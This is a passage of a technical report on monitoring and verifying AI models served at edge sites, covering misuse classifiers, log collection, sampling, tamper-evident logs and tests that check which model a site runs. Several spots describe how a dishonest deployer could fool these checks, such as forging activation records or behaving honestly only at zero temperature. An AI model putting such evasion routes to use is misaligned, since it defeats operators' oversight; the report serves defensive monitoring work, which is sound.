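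Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which more than 100 customers, including Comcast, helped shape. It can also keep the stored text in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's encryption keys, while automated checks run over a rolling window of traffic. Anthropic doesn't charge for it, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage. Until the system is ready, eligible customers get zero retention on the Fable models. On Bedrock, this lasts until December 31, 2026. Anthropic's classifiers still check these customers' requests as they arrive, but for now nobody can search their traffic for patterns that span several weeks.

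The two systems differ most in where the alerts go. Anthropic's go to the customer, whose own staff investigate. That suits a bank worried about a stolen key or a rogue employee, but if the customer is running a scam, the alerts go to the scammers. OpenAI receives its own signal and can act on it, so its design handles dishonest customers better. But OpenAI has to judge the case from a category and a severity level, and a customer it wrongly suspects may have to hand over the text to clear its name. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who works on such systems, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

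For a tenant with 50 edge sites, either design would solve the counting problem, provided all the sites write to one store and the checks run there. Finding links between tenants would require another method. One possibility comes from Google's terms for Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), which allow automated systems to turn prompts into "anonymized shingles". In text analysis, a shingle is a short run of consecutive words, and two texts that share many shingles are probably near-copies. By comparing anonymized shingles from different tenants, an operator could discover that forty accounts were sending the same template without anyone having to read the prompts. The operator would need the tenants' consent, and the method would miss accounts that shared a purpose but used different wording.

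| Remedy | Cost | Privacy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central gateway | Delay on every request; one fault can affect every site | All text passes through one place, perhaps abroad | All accounts and the links between them, for traffic that uses the gateway |
| Small classifier at each site, central counters | GPU time and regular updates at every site | Text stays at the site; the centre learns which accounts raise flags | Known kinds of misuse at all sites, with no text to review |
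| Automated checks on text the customer holds | Storage and more complicated software | Outsiders see alerts only | Patterns over time within one customer; weaker if that customer is dishonest |

Most edge services should probably start with local classifiers and central counters. These add little delay, are compatible with a promise not to store text, and solve the 50-site problem. A gateway makes more sense for the most capable models, which need a large data centre anyway, so the detour adds no delay.

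### What Ansari's ratings assume

Ansari's review, published in September 2026, is the broadest attempt so far to judge which of these tools are ready. It covers twenty mechanisms for governing AI during inference: six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. It rates each one "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". The review draws on academic papers and documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and examines Bedrock in less depth. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view.

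A second person independently rated seven of the twenty. The two raters agreed exactly on five, and the second was one step more cautious on the other two. Ansari reports a weighted kappa of 0.74. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 1 as perfect, and the weighted version counts small disagreements less than large ones. The unweighted kappa is 0.53. Seven items are too few to make either figure reliable, though it is reassuring that the raters never differed by more than one step.

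Fifteen mechanisms are rated as currently deployable, which means only that a major provider already has the underlying technology in production. The two that matter most here are distributed-inference monitoring, which records the region or data centre that served a request, and account tracing, which identifies the caller and follows its requests.

Ansari finds that OpenAI has no built-in distributed monitoring, and that the other companies' records show where the platform accepted and routed a request but not which hardware ran it. An edge operator also needs to know the hardware, since one site may have an old copy of the model that the control plane no longer tracks. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about the software it is running, could provide this information.

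The review then tests each mechanism against twelve kinds of opponent, combining three levels of capability with four roles: the developer, the deployer, the user, and someone who fine-tunes the model or builds software around it. Distributed monitoring and account tracing are each adequate in two cases, partly adequate in two, inadequate in two and irrelevant in the other six. Ansari concludes that the readiness of the twenty mechanisms as a set depends on a cooperative deployer and a user of low or medium capability. None of them is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

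The usefulness of the ratings at the edge depends on that condition. When Comcast hosts Personal AI's model, Comcast is a deployer with a reputation and a contract to protect, and "currently deployable" is a fair description. A tenant that loads its own model onto rented machines is itself the deployer. The ratings are based on evidence from large commercial services, and Ansari treats open-weight models on other people's hardware as a limit on the ratings' coverage.

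### Tenants with open-weight models

On Bedrock, AWS exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from the storage rule it applies to OpenAI's closed models. The exemption makes commercial sense because anyone can download gpt-oss and run it elsewhere, so OpenAI can't make monitoring a condition of access. Akamai also offers gpt-oss on its zero-retention service. AWS and Akamai at least handle each request, and could run a classifier and count the flags if their terms allowed it.

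A tenant that rents a bare server and installs the model itself takes away even that. Any classifier or account history then belongs to the tenant. Fine-tuning can remove the safeguards the supplier trained into the model, as Ansari notes, though controls outside the model can survive. For an edge operator, those controls are mainly knowing who the tenant is and how it pays, and being able to disconnect the server.

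The operator will mostly have to rely on others to report misuse. Even Anthropic, with all its data, finds some cases through intelligence partners and public sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence*. A bank whose customers receive phishing emails might trace them to an address on the operator's network. If the operator has recorded which tenant held that address at the time, it can identify the tenant without reading any prompts. It can then ask the tenant for an explanation before suspending the service, as AWS and Google do.

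To do this, the operator needs a contract clause that allows suspension, a contact at the tenant who responds, and a staff member who reads the complaints mailbox at weekends. A suspended tenant loses access to the machines but still has the weights and could run them elsewhere. It is therefore worth warning other hosts too, as Anthropic does when it shares intelligence with industry partners.

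## Collecting logs from a worldwide network

An operator needs the sites' records at the centre to add up flags from 50 sites, and it needs the saved text to investigate bad advice. Companies that run AI at the edge have published little about how they collect records or text. Cloudflare, a content delivery and security company with servers in more than 330 cities, has published a great deal about collecting logs, including how it lost more than half of its customers' logs for several hours. In May 2026, Cloudflare said its systems handled more than a billion records a second.

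### Adding up inside each data centre

Cloudflare tracks the health of its machines with Prometheus, an open-source program that collects numbers from other software at regular intervals. Each number, such as a count of requests, carries labels such as the site and the error code. Each combination of labels has its own time series, a list of timestamped values. Mierzwa's *How Cloudflare runs Prometheus at scale* uses the example of mugs of drink, where two drinks at two temperatures make four series.

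Series multiply quickly, and each one takes up memory. If a label's values come from outside, such as the web address a visitor typed, anyone can create new series until Prometheus crashes and the engineers lose their monitoring. The misuse counters that an edge operator needs can also create too many series if each site keeps one for every user code in each of five categories of misuse. A tenant with 10,000 users could then create 50,000 series at one site, and a thousand such tenants could create 50 million. The largest of Cloudflare's 916 Prometheus stores held about 30 million series when Mierzwa wrote. Per-account flags therefore belong in an ordinary database, and the metrics should carry only the total for each category.

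Cloudflare now has thousands of small Prometheus stores and uses Thanos software to let engineers query them as one. In *Scaling with safety*, Brahmbhatt, Deems and colleagues count 4.5 billion distinct time series over a year, taking up about 8 petabytes in 17 million stored objects.

At first, Thanos fetched the raw series from every data centre, then decompressed and summed them in one place. Doubling the number of data centres doubled the memory this needed. The central system struggled to complete a global count of about 17 million monitored targets, and a count for a single region took about 42 seconds. Cloudflare then had each data centre compute its own sum and send only the total, and the global count took about 8 seconds. The speedup is more than fivefold, since the 42-second count covered only one region. On a less demanding global query that both systems could finish, the distributed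 version was three to five times faster.

Each site can add up its own counts and send only the totals, because the sum of the local totals equals the overall total. Averaging the sites' percentages, however, can mislead. If one site fails on 5 of 10 requests and another on none of 990, the average of the two error rates is 25%, although only 0.5% of requests failed. Each site therefore has to send its number of failures and its number of requests separately, so that the centre can divide total failures by total requests. Local totals can't be combined into a count of distinct users, because someone who travels between two cities is counted in both.

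Cloudflare also uses these metrics to stop or reverse bad software updates automatically. It tests that system against past incidents, using batches of hundreds of thousands of queries. Engineers handling a live incident need the same database, Thanos, so a proxy holds back the batch queries whenever Thanos starts to fail and gradually lets them through again as it recovers. An AI operator should likewise give its incident investigators priority over routine reports.

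### What telemetry can answer

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the measurements that software reports about itself. Its draft rules for AI, *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, include fields for the model requested, the model that answered, the length of the prompt and output, the reason the model stopped writing, and any error. Recording the text of prompts and outputs is optional, and the rules warn that it probably contains personal data.

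Cloudflare's AI Gateway, which passes requests on to models and logs them, stores the text by default. Cloudflare's *Log AI Gateway request metadata without storing payloads* (2026) introduced a setting that drops the text but keeps details such as the model's name, cost and duration. According to Cloudflare's *Logging*, however, the setting does not change what is exported by Logpush, the service that sends logs to a customer's own storage. A customer could therefore turn off text storage in AI Gateway and still export the text through Logpush.

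Good telemetry can find subtle faults in how a model delivers its answers. A model sometimes pauses for several seconds in the middle of an answer, and an average over the whole request hides the pause. A fixed time limit doesn't help much either, because long answers normally take longer. *LatencyPrism* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Alibaba Cloud that compares each step with the time expected for that workload. The system ran on thousands of processors for more than six months, and its always-on part used under 0.5% of processor time. It scored 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of faults caught, where 1 is perfect.

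Telemetry also provides some evidence about content. If answers become twice as long with a new release, something about the release has changed. But length doesn't help detect invented details, such as a dental appointment that doesn't exist, because they take about as many words as real ones.

| Question | Telemetry | Content log |
|---|---|---|
| Is the site answering, and how fast? | Yes | Unnecessary |
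| Did a new release change the error rate or the length of answers? | Yes | Unnecessary |
| Is one account sending far more than usual? | Yes, if records carry an account code | Also shows what it is asking for |
| Has the model begun to give bad advice? | No | Yes, if someone checks the answers |
| Which users received the bad advice? | At most, everyone who used that release | Yes |
| Is there a kind of misuse that the classifier misses? | Rarely | Yes, by searching the text |

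Telemetry may be more useful for the fifth question than it looks. An operator with no logged text can still warn every tenant that used the faulty release, provided it knows which sites ran the release and when. Some of those tenants may not have been affected, but warning them all is far better than warning none.

### How much text and video there would be

The following estimate is illustrative. It supposes that each of Akamai's roughly 4,400 edge locations ran a model, which they do not at present, and that each site answered 20 requests a second with 4 kilobytes of text per exchange:

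4,400 sites × 20 requests a second × 4 kilobytes = 352 megabytes a second

That comes to about 30 terabytes a day for the network. Cloudflare's *Over 700 million events/second* (2025) reports that the company was moving up to 107 gibibytes of compressed records a second in December 2024, more than 300 times that rate. Each site would send only 80 kilobytes (0.64 megabits) a second, which almost any business connection can carry.

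Suppose one site also receives 50 camera streams at 4 megabits a second each. Forwarding them would take 200 megabits a second, over 300 times the site's text traffic. A 10-terabyte disk at the site would hold about four years of the text but less than five days of the video.

The main limit on collecting text logs is at the centre, where someone has to pay for storage, search through 7.6 billion exchanges a day and justify keeping them. For video, the site's own connection is likely to run out of bandwidth first. It makes sense to keep camera footage at the site briefly and send only the clips around an alert, plus a few random ones to check for events the model missed.

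These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that an average exchange is 4 kilobytes. If tenants send long documents and the average grows to 100 kilobytes, each site would produce 16 megabits a second and the network 760 terabytes a day. Most site connections could still carry this, but the central bill would be 25 times as high.

Commercial logging products may not store as many logs as a worldwide network produces. According to a preview copy of Cloudflare's documentation, which may since have changed, an AI gateway can store 10 million logs and then stops saving new ones. A single site handling 20 requests a second would reach that limit in under six days.

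Old text is also harder to shrink than old metrics. Cloudflare merges last week's per-minute usage figures into hourly ones and later into daily ones. An operator can't average conversations this way, so it has to keep or delete them.

### The lost logs of November 14, 2024

Cloudflare delivers about 4.5 trillion log records to customers on a typical day. On each server, a program called Logfwdr checks a list of customers who have ordered logs and forwards their records. A system called Buftee then holds each customer's records in a separate buffer, or temporary store, so that a problem with one delivery does not delay the others.

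On November 14, 2024, engineers added a new type of log, and a bug then produced a blank list, indicating that no customer wanted logs (Cloudflare, 2024). The engineers noticed and reversed the change in under five minutes, but an old safety rule in Logfwdr had already taken effect. The rule made Logfwdr send every customer's logs if the list was unavailable, because sending extra logs was considered better than sending too few.

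Cloudflare had written that rule when it had fewer customers. Now Buftee had to open a buffer for every customer, and the number of buffers rose from about 1 million to 40 million. Buftee had protection against this kind of surge, but nobody had configured it. The system became so overloaded that engineers could not work with it normally and had to reset and restart it completely. Cloudflare permanently lost about 55% of customers' logs over roughly 3.5 hours, or around 360 billion records if they flow evenly through the day.

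Cloudflare names the blank list and the unconfigured protection as root causes. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the latest Cloudflare public incident write-up* (2024) argues that other conditions also made the failure possible: the send-everything safety rule, the growth in customers, the separate buffers and Buftee's capacity. This account is more useful to other operators, because fixing one bug would have left all those conditions in place. Cloudflare had regularly rehearsed the loss of a data centre, but not the flood that its safety rule could cause. It promised to add regular overload tests.

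Cloudflare's event logs mostly describe requests. If the logs contained AI prompts and answers, the same rule would do a different kind of harm, because sending everybody's logs would copy the text of tenants to whom the operator had promised zero data retention. Five minutes would be enough for a serious breach, even if the buffers handled the load. A site that receives a blank or missing list should keep using the last valid one and raise an alarm.

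### OpenAI's telemetry outage

Four weeks later, a new monitoring tool disrupted ChatGPT, OpenAI's programming interface and its video generator Sora for more than four hours. OpenAI runs its services on hundreds of Kubernetes clusters. In each cluster's control plane, a few API servers receive every request to inspect or change what is running. According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues*, engineers had deployed the tool to collect more detailed measurements of the control planes.

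The tool's settings made every machine in a cluster send resource-intensive requests to the API servers, and each request took more work to process in a larger cluster. If the work per request rises in proportion to the number of machines, the total load rises with the square of that number, so a cluster of 2,000 machines would have 400 times the load of a cluster of 100. The exact relationship may have been different, but such growth explains how a test in a staging cluster the day before could have shown no problem. Engineers had checked how much memory and processor time the tool used, but not how much load it would put on the API servers.

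The fault then stayed hidden while the tool spread. Services in the clusters find one another through DNS, which turns names into network addresses, and DNS depended on the API servers. Each machine saved recent addresses in a cache, so services kept working until the cached addresses expired over the next 20 minutes.

| Time on December 11, 2024 (Pacific) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:51 p.m. | The tool begins to reach the clusters |
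| 3:13 p.m. | Alerts notify engineers |
| 3:16 p.m. | Engineers identify the cause; customers begin to notice |
| 3:20 p.m. | The tool has reached every cluster |
| 3:40 p.m. | The disruption is at its worst |
| 4:36 p.m. | The first cluster recovers |
| 7:38 p.m. | All clusters have recovered |

Engineers knew the cause within three minutes of the alerts, but to remove the tool they needed the same API servers it had overloaded. They shrank the clusters, blocked access to the API servers and added capacity to them, in parallel, until they could use the servers again.

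Monitoring software needs the same staged rollout as a new model, even though it often seems harmless, because it goes onto every machine. A change should go to a few sites first, including the largest, and to more only if those sites stay healthy. An edge network with a small separate cluster at each site would be less exposed to this fault, but a tool that reports from thousands of sites could still overwhelm the system that receives the reports.

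The logs also should not depend on the same machines as the control plane. Prince reports in *Post mortem on the Cloudflare Control Plane and Analytics Outage* that a single outage hit both at Cloudflare in November 2023. Cloudflare restored most of the control plane in about six hours, but the whole incident lasted more than 40.

### Sites that lose their connection

Sites usually handle a lost link to the centre with store-and-forward. The site numbers each record and writes it to its own disk. When the link returns, it sends the backlog in batches, and it deletes a record only after the centre has confirmed receipt. If a confirmation gets lost, the site sends the batch again and the centre uses the numbers to discard duplicates. A gap in the numbers means that records are missing. By contrast, NVIDIA's Dynamo by default drops a batch of records once the upload finally fails.

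In *Air-gapped observability at the edge*, Dautov describes an extreme case from ZEDEDA, a company that manages edge computers. An oil services firm runs AI models on GPUs in trucks that visit wells. Some of the wells handle explosives, so trucks there must switch off their radios. The models keep running, but the central monitoring system loses contact with the trucks and can't signal them to switch their radios back on. At another customer, which makes solar trackers, devices can be out of contact for six months or a year between setup and installation.

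At the illustrative rate of 80 kilobytes a second, a site that is offline for a week accumulates about 48 gigabytes of text. With 10 megabits a second of spare bandwidth, it could send that backlog in about eleven and a half hours while also sending new records. The 50 cameras would produce 15 terabytes in the same week, and that link would never catch up. If thousands of sites reconnect together after a regional fault, each should wait a random time before sending its backlog, much as Cloudflare staggers its batch queries.

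Store-and-forward preserves evidence but does not speed up detection. If a truck is offline for three weeks and its model starts giving dangerous instructions on the first day, the centre does not find out until the truck reconnects. A site that is often offline needs a local check that can stop the model without contacting the centre.

### Keeping a sample

When its buffers fill up, Cloudflare keeps an even sample of the data, which is more useful than random chunks with gaps between them. It stores copies sampled at 100%, 10% and 1%. Each record in a sample has a weight, w, equal to the number of original records it represents, which is 100 in a 1% sample. The estimated total is the sum of the weights, and its variance is the sum of w(w − 1).

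Sampling gives excellent estimates of common events and poor estimates of rare ones. If a 1% sample contains three harmful outputs, the estimated total is 300, with a standard deviation of about 172. The true total could easily be 50 or 600. If the sample contains none, the estimated total and its estimated variance are both zero, even though there may be harmful outputs outside the sample.

Suppose there were really 50 harmful outputs. The chance that a 1% random sample misses all of them is:

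0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

The operator would have to keep about 5.8% of all logs to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of the rare events. Cloudflare acknowledges that sampling may miss extremely rare events, and it now uses unsampled data for billing and security investigations.

According to its documentation, Cloudflare detects network attacks from as few as one packet in 10,000. This works for large attacks because a flood of 10 million packets still leaves a thousand in the sample. Sampling can also catch a faulty model release. If 1% of one site's answers are bad, a 1% sample of its 1.7 million daily exchanges would contain about 170 of them. But it may miss a careful fraudster, whose exchanges, like the 50 outputs, may be too few to appear in the sample.

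An operator can handle both by keeping every exchange that the local classifier flags, plus a random 1% of the rest, for tenants that permit storage. If the classifier flags about 1% of traffic, the network stores about 600 gigabytes a day instead of 30 terabytes. The random sample is necessary because it can contain misuse that the classifier doesn't recognise.

The sample also has to be random. Cloudflare once consistently overestimated how much data one website sent. A program had been picking records at equal intervals, starting with the first in each batch, and the first response to a visitor tends to be larger than later ones. Shuffling the records before sampling fixed the error. A similar shortcut with AI logs could over-represent the start of each conversation, when someone trying to get round a model's safeguards may still be asking innocent questions.

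Sampling whole conversations is better than sampling single exchanges. An operator that samples exchanges independently at 1% keeps, on average, only one in 10,000 two-exchange conversations complete. OpenTelemetry's conventions include a conversation ID, and if every site applies the same sampling rule to that ID, the sites will keep or drop each conversation as a whole, even when it moves between them.

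### Logs that reveal changes

A patient, a dental practice and an operator may later disagree about what a model wrote, and whoever holds the log could have edited it. A tamper-evident log lets others detect such edits, though it does not prevent them. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) notes that the technique is older than today's AI systems. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, already uses it.

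The software organises the log as a Merkle tree. It computes a hash of each record, which changes if anyone alters the record, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until only one hash, the root, remains. To prove that a record is in the log, its holder supplies the record and the neighbouring hash at each level. Anyone who has the root can then repeat the calculation and check that the result matches. A similar proof shows that yesterday's log is the unaltered beginning of today's.

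These proofs are small. In *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), a proof for a log of 10,000 records takes 448 bytes, or fourteen 32-byte hashes. A proof for a full day's log at the illustrative site would take 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. Zhang built the system to record what AI agents do on personal computers, and it handles about 400 actions a second, twenty times the site's 20 requests a second.

Zhang also notes the main weakness, which is that a person with full control of the machine can change a record and rebuild the entire tree with a new root. To limit this, the site has to send its root often, perhaps every minute, to the tenant and to a company with no stake in the dispute. Nobody can then secretly rewrite anything older than the last root sent. If a truck has sent nothing for three weeks, its records from that period don't have this protection.

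A tamper-evident log can still allow deletion. When an exchange's storage period ends, the operator can delete it and keep only its hash, so the rest of the hash tree can still be verified. The operator should add a random number to each record before hashing and delete that number with the text. Otherwise, someone could use the hash to confirm a guess at a short prompt.

No one can check a record that the site never wrote. An operator could prevent most missing records by having the serving software save each record to disk before releasing the answer, but then a full disk would stop the service. A hospital might accept that for advice about medicines, but a dental practice probably wouldn't for its appointment line. The tree also preserves any errors the serving software writes into a record, such as the wrong model name.

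## Checking which model a remote site is running

A site's log can show the right model even when the site behaves like a different one. The Chinese company Moonshot AI faced this problem in 2025, after it released the weights of its Kimi K2 model and other companies began to serve it. Users complained that on some of these services K2 often failed at tool calls, the structured requests a model sends to other programs, such as a request to look up a free appointment. Moonshot sent a set of 4,000 test requests to each service and compared the responses with those from its own service. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* lists the results for November 15, 2025.

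Across twelve outside companies serving the K2-0905 version, the share of tool calls in a valid format ranged from 72% to 100%. Moonshot also used an F1 score to measure whether each company's service called a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's own service. Because of random variation, Moonshot's service averaged only 84% against itself, so Moonshot accepted any score above 80%. Ten companies passed, while Groq scored 70% and Nebius 51%. All of Groq's calls were in a valid format, so a format check alone would have missed its problem.

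Eleven companies served a later model, K2 Thinking, and their valid share ranged from 83% to 100%. One of them, Chutes, made almost twice as many tool calls as Moonshot's own service. On the same day, DeepInfra's format score was 100% on K2-0905 and 87% on K2 Thinking, so a company's good result with one model is weak evidence about its result with another.

Moonshot AI replaced the test in 2026, when it released Kimi K2.6. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the odd scores reported for K2 Thinking to wrong settings, but also describes differences between services as widespread. The new test checks the settings first, then images, long answers, tool calls and programming. Moonshot also promised a public leaderboard.

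These results don't show that anyone cheated. A company could have downloaded exactly the right weights and still done badly.

### Same weights, different behaviour

An engineer who ran K2-0905 on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, worked out how this happens. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, the first attempt produced 218 valid tool calls from the test requests, against 1,286 from Moonshot's service. There were three faults, all in how the software prepared the prompt or read the answer:

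- vLLM dropped a setting that adds a marker to the end of the prompt to show that the model's turn has begun. Without it, K2 often just continued the user's text.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a different data type, and the prompt template then pasted a scrap of program code into the conversation.
- K2 sometimes labelled a tool call in a slightly unusual way, and vLLM threw the whole call away.

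Moonshot corrected the template files, and valid calls rose to 1,007 without any change to the weights. Another 318 calls were still invalid, many of them to tools that the request had not offered. Moonshot's own service uses a component called the Enforcer to prevent such calls, but vLLM had no equivalent. In Moonshot's November results, 72% to 73% of calls were valid at four companies, close to the 73% and 76% for two unmodified open-source serving programs. The four companies were probably running similar software without such a guard.

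An operator therefore has to record every part of a release.

| Part of the release | How two sites can differ |
|---|---|
| Weights | One site has an older or fine-tuned copy |
| Numerical precision | One site stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 |
| Serving software | One version drops the marker that opens the model's turn |
| Prompt template | One site has the template from before a correction |
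| Settings | One site uses a different temperature, which controls randomness |
| Safety filters and format guards | One site has none, or an old version |

The record should also include the type of GPU, because it affects rounding. Some models are designed to run at low precision, such as K2.6, which Moonshot AI releases in a 4-bit format. Low precision becomes a problem when a site lowers it without telling anyone, perhaps because the approved model doesn't fit in its memory. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing AI services, simulates replacing 16-bit arithmetic with 8-bit, and replacing a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters with one that has 8 billion. Edge sites with small GPUs have an obvious reason to make both replacements.

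### Signed lists of files

The easiest check is to compare the files at a site with an approved list. The Open Source Security Foundation published a standard for such lists in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how the publisher computes a hash of every file in the release, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into the fragments, or tokens, a model processes), and signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the list and that no file has changed since.

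A stolen key would let a thief sign a bad model. The system in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* reduces this risk by issuing a certificate that lasts only long enough to sign one model, and by recording each signing in a log. A company that watches the log can discover that an insider has signed a model in its name.

A valid signature does not show that the release is current. The Update Framework's *Security* describes how an attacker can exploit this by offering a site an old release with a known weakness, repeating the same release so that the site never learns of a newer one, or combining files that were never published together. Files can also be mismatched by accident. A site that received new K2 weights but kept the uncorrected template would have a broken model, even though both files were genuine.

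The Update Framework prevents this with separate signed lists. One gives the hash of each file, and another gives the current version of every list. An automated process regularly signs a short statement that identifies the latest version of the second list. The lists expire, and a site refuses any that are older than those it has already seen. An operator returning to an earlier release must therefore publish a new list that names the old files. If a site stays disconnected until its lists expire, the framework lets the operator decide whether the site should keep answering. A week-old list could be reasonable for a dental practice, but perhaps not for a service that gives advice about medicines.

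Signatures leave another gap when somebody compresses the model after its supplier has signed it. This compression, called quantization, stores weights in blocks, each with small whole-number codes and a scale that converts them back into approximate weights. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined Hugging Face's 200 most downloaded collections of models in GGUF, a common format for quantized models. None of the 198 that contained weights included enough information about how its files were made for an outsider to rebuild them exactly. Even honest engineers can produce different files from the same weights, because two processors may round differently when searching for the best scale.

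Liu and Tsai rebuilt seven of eight quantized model files exactly on an ordinary x86 processor after supplying the missing details for four collections. In their tests on newer software, turning off one compiler option made different machines produce identical files, with no measurable loss of quality. An edge operator can avoid most of the problem by quantizing each model once, centrally, and sending the same signed file to every site. A tenant that downloads a quantized model from a stranger has to trust the stranger's claim that it was made from the supplier's weights.

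Even a matching file hash on disk is weak evidence of which model is running. A server that has not restarted since the last update may still hold the old weights in GPU memory. Start-up options can also change the model without changing the file's hash. In the *DiFR* experiments (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), one vLLM option was enough to load a 16-bit Llama model in 4-bit form.

### Comparing samples of answers

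Tests on outputs examine the running model. The easiest kind doesn't require the weights. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asks a model for a random number, colour, animal or city, and records how often it gives each answer. Models' answers aren't very random, and each model has its own pattern of answers. In one test, Qwen3-Max chose 42 every time when asked for a number between 1 and 100, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47.

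To check a site, an auditor collects answers from a trusted copy of the model, then asks the site the same questions several times each. For every question, it calculates the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of answers, which is 0 if the answer frequencies are identical and 1 if no answer appears in both. It averages these divergences and raises an alarm if the average is above a threshold.

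Bruckner tried this on 165 models, using ten questions in four languages. The equal error rate was 7.3% with all 40 combinations of question and language, and 9.5% with 16 combinations, each asked 15 times. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the test wrongly rejects genuine models as often as it wrongly accepts different ones.

Honest services also differ from one another. Two samples from the same model typically had a distance of 0.14, the same model at two providers 0.23, and two different models 0.46. But 10 of 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model were further apart than the closest 5% of comparisons between different models. The largest distance was 0.72, between Cloudflare's and Parasail's copies of Llama 3.2 3B. Bruckner does not treat these differences as evidence of fraud, since updated weights or authorised quantization could also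 explain them. In earlier work that Bruckner cites, Gao, Liang and Guestrin used longer samples of text and found that 11 of 31 commercial services running Llama models differed from Meta's published weights.

### Replaying the tokens

An auditor that has the weights can run a much more sensitive test. Serving software such as vLLM gives every possible next token a score, adds a random number to each, and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so anyone who knows the seed can generate them again. In the method Karvonen and colleagues call Token-DiFR, the auditor feeds the prompt and the site's finished answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, adds the same random numbers, and checks whether the site's token would have won at each position. If it would not have, the auditor measures by how much it lost:

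δ = (ℓ[v] + T·g[v]) − (ℓ[c] + T·g[c])

Here v is the token the auditor's copy would have picked, c is the token the site picked, ℓ is the model's score for a token, T is the temperature and g is the random number. If v and c are the same, δ is zero. The auditor caps very large values of δ and averages over many tokens.

When a site runs the expected model, more than 98% of the tokens match. The rest differ because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in another order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the GPU, the software and how many requests the server is processing together. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one prompt, run 1,000 times with no deliberate randomness, produced 80 different answers.

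The number of tokens an auditor needs depends on how subtle the fault is. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters, with false alarms limited to 1% of honest samples. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Tokens in the sample | 4-bit weights | 8-bit working memory (the KV cache) | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
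| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The paper's headline result is a score above 0.999 for 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, but this doesn't include the limit on false alarms. With the limit, the score is 0.98, which is still very good. The temperature change was undetectable because the honest samples came from two types of GPU, and the normal differences between them hid it. When the auditor used the same GPU type and software as the site, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. One honest set-up, running different serving software, had an average δ of 0.06, slightly more than the 4-bit model's 0.05. An operator with several generations of GPU should therefore keep a separate baseline for each.

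Internal values from a model's calculation reveal more about which model is running than its tokens do. *TOPLOC* (2025) stores a compressed record of some of these values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, and reports detecting every change of model, prompt or precision with no false alarms. Karvonen and colleagues found that its single threshold fails for small changes such as quantization. Their version, Activation-DiFR, detected 4-bit weights from two tokens. If the illustrative site's 20 answers a second averaged 300 tokens each, TOPLOC's records would add about 48 kilobytes a second to its 80 kilobytes of text.

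A site could get around these records by writing an answer some other way and then running the approved model over it to produce a valid record. This would save no money, so the method still deters a site that wants to cut costs, but not one that wants to change what users read.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried the token test on five public services running Llama 3.1 8B, setting the temperature to zero so they did not need the seeds. Groq's results were close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit precision it advertised. The other three differed more, and two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, were using an older prompt template. A dishonest service could pass by running the approved model only when the temperature is zero. An operator that controls the serving software can prevent this by setting the seed itself and testing at the normal temperature.

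A successor, *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), aims to remove the uncertainty about honest hardware. Cankaya found that repeated runs gave bit-identical results if the GPU type, software versions, precision, division of work between GPUs and number of requests processed together all stayed the same. Only the number of requests normally changes while a server is running, and recording it takes one extra number per step. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of four types of NVIDIA GPU on a CPU, so an auditor would not need to own every type in the network. The main exception was some software for quantized models that adds numbers in an unpredictable order. The emulation tests mostly covered single layers of a small model, Qwen 3 4B, plus one complete pass, so the method needs trials on larger models before an operator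 relies on it.

All the replay methods require the weights. Zero-knowledge proofs, which let a site prove a calculation without revealing the weights, would avoid this but are far too slow for routine use. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) reports that the most efficient earlier system uses 71 to 93 times the GPU time of processing the prompt normally. That system also proves the calculation for a whole-number approximation of the model, and an honest site's ordinary arithmetic can differ from it so much that the site can't produce a proof.

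### Attestation by the hardware

Attestation lets the auditor identify the software from signed hashes instead of inferring it from its answers. A processor that supports attestation contains a private key certified by its manufacturer. As the machine starts, the hardware and the first programs to load compute hashes of the software that follows. The auditor sends a fresh random number, and the processor signs that number together with the hashes. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the hashes against its approved list. Because the random number is new each time, the site cannot replay an old response.

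The statement covers only what someone has set up to be measured. If the hashes include the operating system and vLLM but not the prompt template, a site with the old K2 template would pass. The measured software therefore has to hash the weights, template and settings as it loads them, and block later changes. The statement should also cover the encryption key that secures users' connections, because otherwise a site could show the auditor one machine and serve its users from another.

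Attestation also requires trust in the chip maker's keys and firmware, and *FlashProve-Next* notes that it ties an operator to particular GPUs. An edge network with both old and new hardware may be able to use attestation at only some sites.

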